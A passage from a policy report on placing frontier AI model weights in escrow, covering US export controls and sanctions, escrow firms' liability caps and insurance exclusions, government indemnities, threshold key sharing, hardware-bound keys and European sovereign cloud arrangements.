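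Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank. On 6 April 2022 the United States imposed full sanctions on both. The EU had not sanctioned the Dutch bank, but suppliers that feared breaking the American rules withdrew the IT services it needed. The bank could no longer operate, although it had not run out of money, and a court in Amsterdam declared it bankrupt on 22 April.

If an escrow agent honoured its contract and defied the US government, its cloud provider, its bank and the companies that maintain its security systems might all stop serving it, whether or not British law required them to. The agent might then be unable to deliver the weights or look after its other customers' deposits. Before promising to resist American pressure, it would need suppliers that could also resist it.

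English courts may also accept a company's decision to follow American sanctions. Cynergy Bank, a British bank, owed interest on a £30 million loan from Lamesa, a Cypriot company owned by the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg. The United States sanctioned Vekselberg in April 2018, but at the time Britain and the EU had not. Cynergy stopped paying because foreign banks that did significant business with him risked American penalties. The contract excused a missed payment if the bank withheld it to comply with a mandatory law, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that this clause covered the risk of American penalties. A beneficiary should check its escrow agreement for a similar clause. It could ask the agent to remove the clause, though an agent with American business would probably refuse to sign without one.

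### Could anyone authorise the release beforehand?

If the US government can forbid a release on the day it is due, the parties could get its consent earlier or store the weights where it has less power, but in either case somebody could still take the protection away.

#### A treaty exemption

A defence trade treaty that the United States signed with Britain in 2007 lets approved companies and government bodies in the two countries exchange many military items without a licence for each one. The treaty excludes some sensitive items, and sending anything outside the approved group generally requires American permission. A treaty on AI could similarly exempt the release of escrowed weights to named governments from licensing.

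G7 leaders discussed a looser arrangement at their June 2026 summit, while the controls on Anthropic were in force. President Macron asked for wider access to Mythos so that Europe could protect its infrastructure. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the compromise was that some states or companies could become "trusted partners" if they accepted conditions that satisfied the United States. This could help a government get access in ordinary times, but it would not support an escrow, because Washington could withdraw that status just when the partner wanted the escrowed weights.

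A treaty with the force of American law would be firmer, since Commerce could not override it with a letter. But Congress could override it with a later law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, and the courts have not stopped them. The beneficiary's best protection would be a long notice period, with the exemption still in force, and a clause making the notice itself a release condition. A president who wanted to end the treaty would then have to accept that the weights would be released first, so American negotiators would resist these terms.

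Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, but their comparison with satellite navigation shows that allies may put little trust in such guarantees. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European countries still paid for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

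#### A licence in advance

The parties could instead ask Commerce for a re-export licence when they sign the escrow agreement. This would be most useful if the developer later went bankrupt, because the agent would already have permission and could deliver the weights without waiting for advice.

It would be much weaker against a cut-off. Export licences normally last four years, and BIS can suspend or revoke one without notice. A single letter could order an end to service for a foreign government and cancel that government's licence. Commerce may not make the decision alone. BIS (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Congress could pass a law to limit revocation, but a later Congress could repeal it.

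The licence should also cover all later versions of the model. If it named a single model, the developer would need a new licence for every release, and officials could weaken the escrow by delaying approvals. The Commerce Department may be reluctant, however, to license models whose abilities nobody yet knows.

A licence is safest when the parties use it immediately. If the developer sent the weights and the key to the beneficiary as soon as Commerce approved, a later revocation could not undo the transfer, but the arrangement would no longer be an escrow.

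#### Custody outside the United States

The weights are still subject to American export law if the deposit moves abroad, because they are of US origin, but the move can make that law harder to enforce. A firm with no American owners, offices, staff or suppliers would have much less to lose than Escode. Its managers might still risk arrest if they travelled to the United States, and a denial order would stop other American companies from depositing their code with the firm.

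The US government would still control the supply of new weights, because it could forbid the developer to make further deposits. It would probably forbid even the first deposit if it learned that the parties had chosen the agent for its ability to ignore American orders.

US export controls on the beneficiary's computers could further weaken the arrangement. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule asserts power over companies that possess advanced chips under US export control, including foreign data centres. The rule mainly targets computing power for China, and WilmerHale questions whether Congress gave BIS all the authority it claims. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS may add more countries. A government that planned to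 buy its chips after a release could need American permission for those as well.

The host country would have power over the deposit too. British ministers could use their own export controls or sanctions to block a release, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with Washington, or they could order the agent to ignore the American ban.

Britain did something similar in 1982. In June that year, President Reagan extended US export controls to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to stop them supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Several European governments objected because the companies had already signed contracts. In August, Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies to obey the American controls. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors. When it did, Washington cut the subsidiary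 off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

The 1980 Act is still in force, so British ministers could try to protect a release of weights in the same way. They would first have to find that the American measure damaged, or threatened to damage, British trading interests. In 1982 British companies stood to lose valuable contracts. If the only loser was another country's government, ministers would find this harder to show and would have less reason to annoy the American government. The beneficiary would do better with a host country that relied on the same model and had its own deposit in the same vault, because that country's ministers would need the American ban to fail as much as the beneficiary did.

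## Liability limits and insurance

If an escrow agent lets a thief take the weights, or fails to deliver them when it should, the developer or the government can sue it. Standard escrow contracts cap damages at very low amounts, sometimes a few thousand dollars, because the fees are also low. A firm that charges a bank £2,000 a year can't guarantee the value of the bank's payment system.

### What the contracts promise to pay

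Published agreements from three escrow firms show how much a customer could recover. Iron Mountain's Louisiana form appears in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget's *Agenda* (2018). The firm also signed ICANN's *Registry Data Escrow Agreement* (2011), which covered registration data for the .xxx domain. Escrow London, a competitor, published its *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021). NCC Group's terms appear in its *Terms and Conditions for Escrow Services* (2018) and in an undated clause from other agreements, reproduced in Law Insider's *NCC's Liability*.

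| Agreement | Most the agent would normally pay | Main exceptions to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Mountain, .xxx data, 2011 | One year's fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, death or injury |
| Iron Mountain, Louisiana form, 2016 | One year's fees | Proven gross negligence, wilful misconduct, death or injury |
| NCC Group, standard terms, 2018 | £2.5 million in total | Fraud, death or injury |
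| Escrow London, US template, 2021 | One year's fees | Death or injury |
| NCC Group, other agreements, undated | £500,000, and only for negligent loss of or damage to the deposit | Death or injury |

At the prices listed in the Louisiana form, fees for one deposit and one beneficiary are $4,575 in the first year and $2,000 in each later year. To recover more than a year's fees, a developer would generally have to prove gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. If an employee fell for a convincing fake email, that might not count as gross negligence.

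NCC Group's terms cap its liability at £2.5 million and exclude lost profit, revenue, goodwill, reputation and opportunity. These would be nearly all of a developer's losses if its weights leaked, so it might recover almost nothing. English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for large businesses that had good lawyers.

Smaller clauses limit agents' liability for some of the risks that matter most for weights. Under the Louisiana form, Iron Mountain may send deposits by a commercial courier and isn't responsible if the courier loses them. Escrow London accepts no liability for the security of data sent over the internet. Under NCC Group's verification terms, a test report does not guarantee that anyone can build a working program from the deposit. An undated clause in Law Insider's *Iron Mountain Sample Clauses* limits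 a customer's remedy for substandard service to a refund of the fees for that service.

Customers also agree to indemnify the agent. In the Louisiana form, the developer must pay for any claim that the escrow infringes another party's intellectual property. Escrow London's template makes the developer and the beneficiary jointly responsible for the firm's costs in a dispute between them, so the firm could collect the full amount from either.

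A government that lost its deposit to an official order would probably get no compensation. Under the .xxx agreement, Iron Mountain owes nothing for a disclosure that a court or government requires, once any challenge to the order has failed. Under NCC Group's verification terms, the firm does not have to apply for a licence or take any step that might break export-control law, including releasing the deposit. A beneficiary whose agreement contained a clause like this would have little chance of winning damages in London from an agent that obeyed an American ban. NCC Group's customers must also promise that no export controls apply to the material, which an American developer could hardly do for its weights.

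Large customers can negotiate better terms. Iron Mountain's annual report for 2025 says that its contracts typically limit its liability for lost or damaged records, but that some contracts with large customers and governments have no limit. The report concerns its storage and data-centre businesses, not escrow. A government could ask an escrow agent to accept unlimited liability too, but the agent could pay only as much as its assets and insurance allowed.

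### What insurance would pay for

The Louisiana form required Iron Mountain to carry $1 million of professional liability insurance and $2 million of crime insurance for each incident. It also required $5 million of umbrella cover, which pays once certain other policies run out. It did not mention cyber insurance.

These sums are much larger than the contract's limit, but a liability policy pays only what the firm legally owes. If the contract limits a claim to $2,000, the insurer pays no more than that. The parties would have to raise the limit and the insurance together, and they would need the insurer's agreement, because many policies exclude liability that a firm takes on only by contract.

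| Policy | What it usually pays for | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity | Claims that the agent did its work negligently, such as releasing a deposit to the wrong party | Deliberate wrongdoing, and promises beyond the agent's ordinary legal duties |
| Cyber | Investigating an attack, restoring data, lost business and claims from customers | The market value of the stolen weights |
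| Crime | Money, securities or physical property stolen by employees or outsiders | The value of confidential information |
| Property | Repairing the vault and replacing damaged equipment | Anything beyond the price of the drives and perhaps the cost of copying files back |

None of these policies covers the main loss well. If a thief copied the weights and left the drives in place, a property insurer might pay nothing. A claim under the professional or cyber policy would depend on what the agent owed the developer.

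#### Attacks by states

An escrow agent has most reason to fear theft by a foreign intelligence service, and cyber insurers have been trying to limit what they pay for attacks by states. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, told its members to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The requirement applied to stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023.

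The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, has published four types of model clause that exclude losses from state cyber operations. The strictest excludes all such losses, and the 2023 wording defines these operations broadly enough to include copying information. The other three exclude losses from operations that form part of a war or do major harm to a state's essential services, security or defence. One of these three also sets a lower coverage limit for the state operations it does cover.

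A policy with the strictest clause would not pay for weights that a foreign intelligence service stole over a network. Under the other clauses, the insurer would have to show that the theft did major harm to a state's security to refuse payment. It might argue that a rival state now had a model that could find flaws in the country's power grid. This argument would be stronger for more dangerous models, so the insurance would be least reliable for the deposits that most needed it.

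The insurer would also have to prove that a state was responsible. Some versions of the clauses let the parties consider whether the government of the country where the computers are located has officially blamed another state. That government may know who was responsible but stay silent to protect its sources.

Older war exclusions gave insurers less protection. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies after the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" did not apply, and the remaining insurers later settled. An agent whose policy has the older wording might therefore have a better claim than one with a newer policy.

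#### AI exclusions

Some insurers have also begun to exclude losses connected with AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

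Insurers wrote these exclusions mainly for businesses that use AI. Storing an encrypted file might fall outside them, but an agent that ran the model to verify it would be using AI. If criminals injured people with the help of a stolen copy, an insurer could argue that the injuries arose from generative AI. An agent should ask its insurers to confirm in writing that its policies cover storing, testing and releasing weights.

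#### How much cover one buyer can get

No reliable public figure exists for the most cyber insurance a single company can buy. Brokers build the largest programmes from many insurers' policies, and buyers seldom disclose the total for fear of encouraging extortion. One of the larger disclosed amounts is $400 million, which the American bank Capital One reported after a hacker took data on more than 100 million people in 2019.

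Capital One was a large bank with a long financial record, and insurers could price its coverage using data from many earlier breaches. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a frontier model from an escrow agent, so an insurer would have to guess both how likely a theft was and how much it would cost, and would probably offer less coverage or charge a high premium.

### A billion-dollar model

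Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Suppose a developer deposits a model that cost $1 billion, and a thief copies it because the agent was negligent. The table compares that cost with the money that might be available, assuming an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound.

| Possible source of payment | Amount | Share of $1 billion |
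|---|---|---|
| Contract limit in the Louisiana form, after the first year | $2,000 | 0.0002% |
| Contract limit in NCC Group's 2018 terms | $3.4 million | 0.3% |
| Professional and umbrella insurance in the Louisiana form | $6 million | 0.6% |
| Escode's enterprise value | $371 million | 37% |
| Insurance as large as Capital One's | $400 million | 40% |

The developer could not add these amounts together, because the contract limit also restricts what an insurer owes. Escode's value here is the £275.0 million that NCC Group reported when it completed the sale, not cash it holds. Much of that value depends on customers who might leave after such a theft, and any secured lenders would be paid before the developer. BusinessCloud puts Escode's adjusted yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at £30.9 million. Paying $1 billion would take 24 years of such earnings.

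The insurance would also be expensive. If an insurer thought there was a 1 per cent chance of a total loss each year, $400 million of cover would cost at least $4 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. The premium for this one deposit would be more than 4 per cent of Escode's revenue, and the developer or the beneficiary would have to pay it.

### Who loses what

The cost of training is only a rough guide to the developer's loss from a theft, because the developer can still sell its model. It loses exclusive control, and the value of that control depends on who has the copy and how soon better models appear. A foreign intelligence service might never sell the model, while a competitor could use it to win customers or catch up on years of research.

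After a theft, damages could replace some of the developer's lost income, but they can't make the weights secret again. A thief who returns the drive can keep another copy, and the developer has no way to check.

The government suffers a different loss if the agent destroys the deposit or refuses to release it. Money would be more useful here because the government could spend it on chips, engineers and another developer's model, though there might be no comparable model to buy if every frontier developer were under the same export ban. The Louisiana form excludes the cost of substitute services, except a substitute escrow, so the agreement would have to cover that cost. If the agreement set a fixed payment for each day of delay, the government would not have to prove what a day without the model was worth.

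People who never signed the agreement could suffer the greatest harm. For example, criminals might use stolen weights to shut down a hospital. The contract's limits would not bind the hospital or its patients, so in theory the agent could face unlimited claims. But to win, the hospital or patients would have to show that the agent owed them a duty of care and that the criminals could not have done the same with another model. Courts are usually slow to hold one party responsible for another's crime. Still, a few successful claims could bankrupt a small firm and leave nothing for later victims.

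### Liability as a reason to be careful

The threat of damages is supposed to make a firm careful. It works badly when the possible loss is far greater than the firm can pay. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

Suppose an agent could spend $5 million a year on guards and equipment that cut the yearly chance of theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cause $1 billion of harm, this would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, twice its cost. But if the contract limits damages to NCC Group's £2.5 million, the agent would save an average of only about $34,000 a year in damages, and under the Louisiana form it would save $20. An agent that considered only damages would therefore not spend the money.

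A theft could damage an escrow firm's reputation as well as expose it to a lawsuit. Iron Mountain calls its reputation for secure storage "critical to the success of our business", and reputation must matter even more to a firm that sells little except trust. If a theft would destroy all of Escode's value, the extra security would save its owner an average of $3.7 million a year. That is a hundred times the saving if the owner's loss were capped at NCC Group's contract limit, but still less than the $5 million cost.

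Concern for its reputation also gives an escrow agent less reason to guard against spies than against burglars, because theft by spies is more likely to go unnoticed. Customers can't punish a theft that nobody discovers, and a private equity owner may have sold the firm by the time the theft is discovered.

Audits can deal with part of this problem because they can take place before any theft. The agreement could require the extra guards, let the developer and the government check that they are there, and make the customers pay for them. Insurers can help because they often inspect a firm before covering it and charge more if its security is poor. Paying for security directly and testing it often would protect weights better than a promise of large damages. Some liability, particularly for deliberate misconduct, would still give the agent's managers a reason to take the audits seriously.

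### A government indemnity

Governments sometimes promise to pay for losses that private firms and insurers can't cover. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear power stations without a limit on their liability for an accident.

Under the Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers provide some $16 billion, most of it from the industry, and Congress decides what to do above that amount. Frontier developers could set up a similar pool, with each promising to contribute after a theft from an escrow agent. But the American nuclear pool has about 95 reactors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. To cover $1 billion, five of them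 would have to promise $200 million each, and they might not want to compensate a competitor.

The Act covers harm to the public, such as injuries and property damage, but not the loss of the operator's own reactor. A comparable scheme for weights would compensate the hospital in the earlier example, but not the developer for its lost secret.

The federal government gives more direct protection to contractors at its own nuclear sites, where the Department of Energy promises to cover their liability for an accident. A contractor with that promise has less reason to fear a lawsuit, so Congress also allowed the department to fine contractors that break its safety rules. An indemnity for an escrow agent would need similar fines for security failures, with a rule against passing those fines on to the state.

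Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is more flexible. It allows certain American agencies to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks if this would help national defence. The indemnity usually covers losses above the contractor's insurance, but not those caused by its senior managers' wilful misconduct or bad faith. The Pentagon could perhaps use this law for an agent that held weights as part of an American defence programme. Its use would be much harder to justify for an agent that held them so that foreigners could keep a model after the American government had cut them off.

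#### Backing and neutrality

A state that agrees to pay for an agent's mistakes will probably insist on inspecting the vault, approving the security plan and taking over the defence of any lawsuit. It can also threaten to end the indemnity, and private insurers would be unlikely to replace it. An American indemnity would therefore give the US government another way to stop a release. If the beneficiary provided the only indemnity, the developer would worry that the agent would favour the beneficiary in a dispute.

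Dividing the risks among several states would be fairer. The country that hosts the vault could cover theft, since its police and intelligence services are best placed to prevent it. The beneficiary could cover harm caused by its own use of the model after a release. To protect the agent from pressure, each promise of cover should last as long as the deposit, and a tribunal should decide disputed claims. The host would need a good reason to accept so large a risk, such as a fee or a deposit of its own.

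Penalties for releasing the weights against American orders would still be a problem. The United States would not compensate an agent for disobeying it, so the beneficiary would have to. The beneficiary could reimburse fines and lost business if the courts in its own country and the agent's allowed this, but payment would not keep the agent's managers out of prison or lift a denial order.

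## Ways to rely less on one escrow firm

Insurers and governments can pay for some of the harm after an escrow firm fails, but the parties can also arrange the escrow so that one firm's failure does less harm. The table shows four ways to do this and compares each with a single firm that holds readable weights. The comparison uses the four tests for a custodian: keeping the weights secret, keeping them usable, releasing them when a release is due, and refusing otherwise.

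| Arrangement | What improves | What gets worse | Work left for a private firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several holders share the key to encrypted weights | Secrecy and refusal, and release if the holders are in different states | Usability, because tests and releases need more people | Storing the encrypted files, or holding one share of the key |
| The key works only on approved machines | Secrecy and refusal, and usability while relations are good | Release, because others can stop renewing the key | Checking the approved software, or running the service that issues keys |
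| A cloud company keeps a standby copy of its own code | Usability, if people who know the code maintain the copy | Release, if the company still controls the copy | Storing the copy independently and testing it |
| A government stores an open model | Release, because nobody else has to agree | Usability, because the strongest models are not open | Keeping an archive and checking the files for tampering |

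### Splitting the key among several holders

The developer can encrypt the weights before sending them to the escrow firm. US export rules generally allow this transfer without a licence if the firm doesn't have the key. The key is a random number of up to 78 digits, so it is far easier to divide among several people than the weights are.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this, now called a threshold scheme. Suppose there are *n* holders and any *k* of them should be able to recover the key *s*. The developer picks a prime number *p* larger than the key and writes down a polynomial of degree *k* − 1:

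*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*k*−1</sup> (mod *p*)

The key is *f*(0), and the other coefficients are random. "Mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*, so every result is a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1. These numbers form a finite field, which is a finite set that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The first holder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on.

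Two points determine a straight line, and *k* points likewise determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, so any *k* holders can work out *f*(0). If fewer than *k* holders combine their shares, every possible key still fits those shares equally well.

Here is an example with five holders, three of whom must cooperate. The key is 13, the prime is 31, and the developer's random coefficients are 7 and 5:

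*f*(*x*) = 13 + 7*x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup> (mod 31)

The five shares are 25, 16, 17, 28 and 18. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the standard formula for recovering a polynomial's value at zero is 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). This gives 75 − 48 + 17 = 44, and subtracting 31 leaves 13. For holders 3, 4 and 5, the formula is 10*f*(3) − 15*f*(4) + 6*f*(5), which gives −142. Adding 31 five times gives 13 again.

If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they learn that the key is 27 plus the third holder's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, so the key could be too. A real key has far too many possible values for any computer to search, and even a computer that could try them all could not tell from the shares which was right.

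#### Using the scheme for a model that changes

A frontier developer may release a new model every few months, and calling five holders together each time would be slow. The developer can avoid this by using a linked public and private key. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key opens it. The holders share the private key once, and the developer uses the public key to lock each new deposit without involving them.

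The holders also have to avoid creating a new single point of failure at release. If all three send their shares to the escrow firm, the firm can read the weights, so they could send the shares straight to the beneficiary instead. With a related method called threshold decryption, each holder does part of the decryption on its own machine, so the private key never exists in one place.

Testing is harder than with a single firm, because someone still has to run the unencrypted model. The developer and the agent could test it first, then encrypt it in front of inspectors from both sides. The agent can later use checksums to confirm that the encrypted files haven't changed. The holders could also practise by decrypting a dummy file encrypted with the same public key, which would show whether they still had their shares and could cooperate quickly.

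The holders can still open the deposit if any two of them lose their shares, but not if three do. They can replace their shares without changing the key by adding a new random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. This would be useful if the escrow firm held a share and was about to be sold, as Escode was in 2026. The old shares would not work with the new ones, but three holders who had secretly kept their old shares could still combine them to recover the key.

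#### How much five holders help

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in a given year that a government forces any one holder to disclose its share, and that the five risks are independent. The 10 per cent is an assumption chosen for the example. The chance that governments force at least three holders is:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00856

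That is about 0.86 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one firm held the whole key. A government can also order holders to withhold their shares. If three obey, the remaining two can't open the deposit. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of obeying, the chance of a blocked release is also 0.86 per cent. Changing the threshold would reduce one risk and increase the other.

| Shares needed | Chance of forced disclosure | Chance of a blocked release |
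|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A developer would probably ask for four of five, because it cannot recall leaked weights. A government that feared a cut-off would prefer two, so three is the obvious compromise.

The gain disappears if one state can compel three or more of the five holders. That state has to make only one decision, and if the chance of that decision is 10 per cent, five holders are no safer than one. If a state could compel only two holders together, and the risks to the other three stayed independent, the chance of forced disclosure would be 2.8 per cent.

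*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in a system built for the Chinese government. The system links AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, to their legal owners without revealing the owners to businesses. The Ministry of Public Security knows the people's identities, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which coded identity. Neither agency can identify an agent's owner alone, but a state that compels both can. The paper argues that dividing the information between two agencies at least leaves a record in both, while a purely cryptographic split might not. An escrow agreement could create a similar record by requiring each holder to log every request for its share and, if the law allows, tell the other holders.

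For frontier weights, orders to withhold shares are likely to be much more correlated across holders than orders to disclose them. Each of the five governments would need its own reason to demand a share, but a single US export ban could cover all five holders, wherever they were, because the weights are of US origin and handing over a share might help to release them. A holder with American customers would probably obey for the same reasons as Escode. The scheme therefore protects the weights' secrecy better than it protects the beneficiary against a US cut-off, unless at least three holders are in a position to defy a US ban.

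Escode could hold one share, but the other four should not all go to firms that also rely on American software and banks. A central bank, a national archive or a public body in a country with its own deposit might be more willing to resist. The beneficiary will want a share too, and the developer may ask for one in return. During a cut-off, the beneficiary would have its own share but not the developer's, so it would need two of the three outside holders. The chance of a blocked release would then rise to 2.8 per cent, as would the chance that the beneficiary could force two outside holders to help it open the deposit early.

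### Keys that work only on approved machines

After an ordinary release, the beneficiary has readable weights that it could give to an ally or lose to a thief. Developers would have less to fear if a government could run the model without being able to read the weights.

It is difficult to run a model while keeping its weights secret. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, published by Anthropic, explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, as well as to the questions and answers. The usual solution is confidential computing, in which only a protected area of the chips can read the weights.

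In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that specialises in confidential computing, released a draft standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to run them. The developer and a custodian both sign it. A government's machine would then start the model as follows:

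1. The machine asks a key broker, a service that the custodian runs, for the key to the encrypted weights.
2. The broker replies with a challenge that works only once, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The machine's main processor, and its AI chips if the manifest requires it, sign evidence that includes the challenge and a code calculated from the software they are running.
4. The broker checks that the signatures come from genuine hardware, that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates, and that the software is on the approved list.
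5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only that protected area can read it.
6. The machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it has to stop the model and erase the key.

A developer could use this system to put a working copy in a government's data centre long before any dispute. Officials would use the copy every day, so they would soon notice if it was much worse than the developer's online service, and their engineers would already know how to run it. The manifest identifies the exact weights, which would also make it harder to substitute another model unnoticed.

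The government would then face a cut-off when its permission ran out. If the permission lasted 90 days and the machine renewed it only at the end, the developer's home state could issue its order on day 89 and leave the government with one day. If the machine instead renewed the permission every day, each time for the next 90 days, the government would always have nearly three months left. That might be long enough to settle a dispute over release, but the developer would have to wait just as long to stop a machine it suspected was being misused.

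The threshold scheme could also apply to renewals. If any three of five holders could approve one, neither the developer nor a single escrow firm could end the service alone. A release condition could also change the terms, for example by giving the government a permission that never expires. The machine would have to contain that rule from the start, because an export ban might stop the developer from updating it.

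#### Who could still turn it off

Chip makers, as well as the custodian, could stop the model, because the certificate check relies on companies such as NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, all of which are American. If Washington ordered them to revoke the certificates for a government's chips, the broker would refuse to renew the key. A broker that ignored revocations could keep the model running, but it would also accept chips that a thief had compromised.

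Whoever runs the data centre can switch it off. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists availability among the things customers must trust the platform's operator to provide, although the operator gets no access to unencrypted weights or keys. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar system for releasing keys, and its summary says the protection does not cover attacks on availability. A beneficiary would therefore want the machines in its own building.

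Future chips may add new ways to disable a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could shut down large groups of chips, remotely or automatically, if they exceeded a set limit, so that governments could pause dangerous AI training. A country that relied on such chips to run a deposited model would need to know who could order a shutdown and whether the limit applied to running models as well as training them.

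#### What nobody has shown yet

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers, according to Help Net Security. The public demonstration runs only in a single ordinary program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. The standard's 91 public tests check whether the program follows its own rules, but they omit the cryptographic checks on AI chips. In Siddique's example, the broker released the placeholder for approved software and refused it for a changed version, but no model was involved.

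A frontier model would be a much harder test because it runs on many connected chips, and every chip and connection that handled readable weights would need protection. OPAQUE's published test does not show that the exchange works on that scale, or that a machine erases the key when its permission ends. Siddique notes that a status change in the software does not prove that the memory is empty. The system also needs a clock that the machine's owner can't turn back.

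The software on the approved list could be unsafe. The check proves only which program is running, so a program with a function for exporting weights would pass if the parties had approved it. Independent engineers would have to read the code before each approval. An escrow firm could do this work, which resembles its existing verification business, but it would need people with much rarer skills.

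Physical attacks are the most serious weakness, because the government would own the machines and could study them in private for years. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their evidence, and showed that a machine could then pass NVIDIA's checks without protecting the model. As Help Net Security points out, a broker can't tell whether a valid signature comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted its key.

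Some sellers promise more than this. Corvex (2026), which announced a system for protecting weights on other companies' machines in March, called the protection "a certainty". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious about today's chips but describes a possible improvement called FlexHEG, in which an extra processor controls the AI chip from inside a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips. Until then, the developer would need inspectors or seals at the government's data centre.

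American export law may apply less strictly to this arrangement than to an ordinary release, since no person could read the weights. But that argument is untested, and the Commerce Department could reply that a foreign government would still have full use of the model.

### Standby code for European clouds

Microsoft and Amazon have both tried to reassure European customers who fear an American cut-off. Their arrangements protect the software behind cloud services, and neither company has extended its promise to frontier model weights. The arrangements still show what large American companies will offer without giving an independent firm control.

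Microsoft's 2025 pledge gave its European partners, not its customers, the right to use the code it promised to store in Switzerland. It already had arrangements with partners for two national clouds, Bleu in France (owned by Capgemini and Orange) and Delos in Germany (a subsidiary of the software company SAP). For its ordinary public cloud, which serves many more customers, Microsoft promised only to pursue such arrangements.

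In *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*, Amazon promised that authorised employees who live in the EU would have independent access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. The service opened in January 2026. Its first site is in the German state of Brandenburg, and companies incorporated under German law run it with staff based in the EU, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*.

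| | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the copy | European partner companies | Amazon's own EU-resident employees |
| When they may use it | When a court requires Microsoft to suspend services | In extreme circumstances, such as a loss of communications |
| Who keeps the copy | No custodian named | No outside custodian named |
| Progress by 2026 | A continuity partnership with Delos, with no news of the Swiss copy in the April update | The cloud is open |

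Microsoft's condition is narrow. The order that cut off Anthropic's models came from the Commerce Department, and no court had required it. Microsoft has promised to fight a similar order in court, and the partners' right to the code might not begin until it lost. If Microsoft had to obey the order in the meantime, customers could lose their service for months. A government negotiating its own contract should ask for a right that begins with any official order to stop the service.

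Amazon's copy does better on usability because engineers who maintain a service every day are much more likely to notice a missing tool than an escrow agent that checks a deposit once a year. AWS also claims that its European cloud has no critical dependencies outside the EU and can run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world.

But an order to the parent company is a different problem from a broken connection. When the cloud opened, a software developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked what would prevent Amazon or the US government from disabling it remotely, and whether it relied on licences or updates that someone outside the EU could withdraw. Amazon has given the cloud an advisory board of five EU citizens, who are legally obliged to act in the cloud's best interest. Only two of them are independent of Amazon, according to AWS, and the board's role is advisory. Amazon still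 owns the business, and its own employees hold the copy of the source code.

According to Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, a similar board made up entirely of European nationals now oversees Microsoft's activities in Europe. Such boards may slow an improper order from head office, but a parent company must still obey its own government. An American parent could face penalties if its European subsidiary continued a service that the US government had banned.

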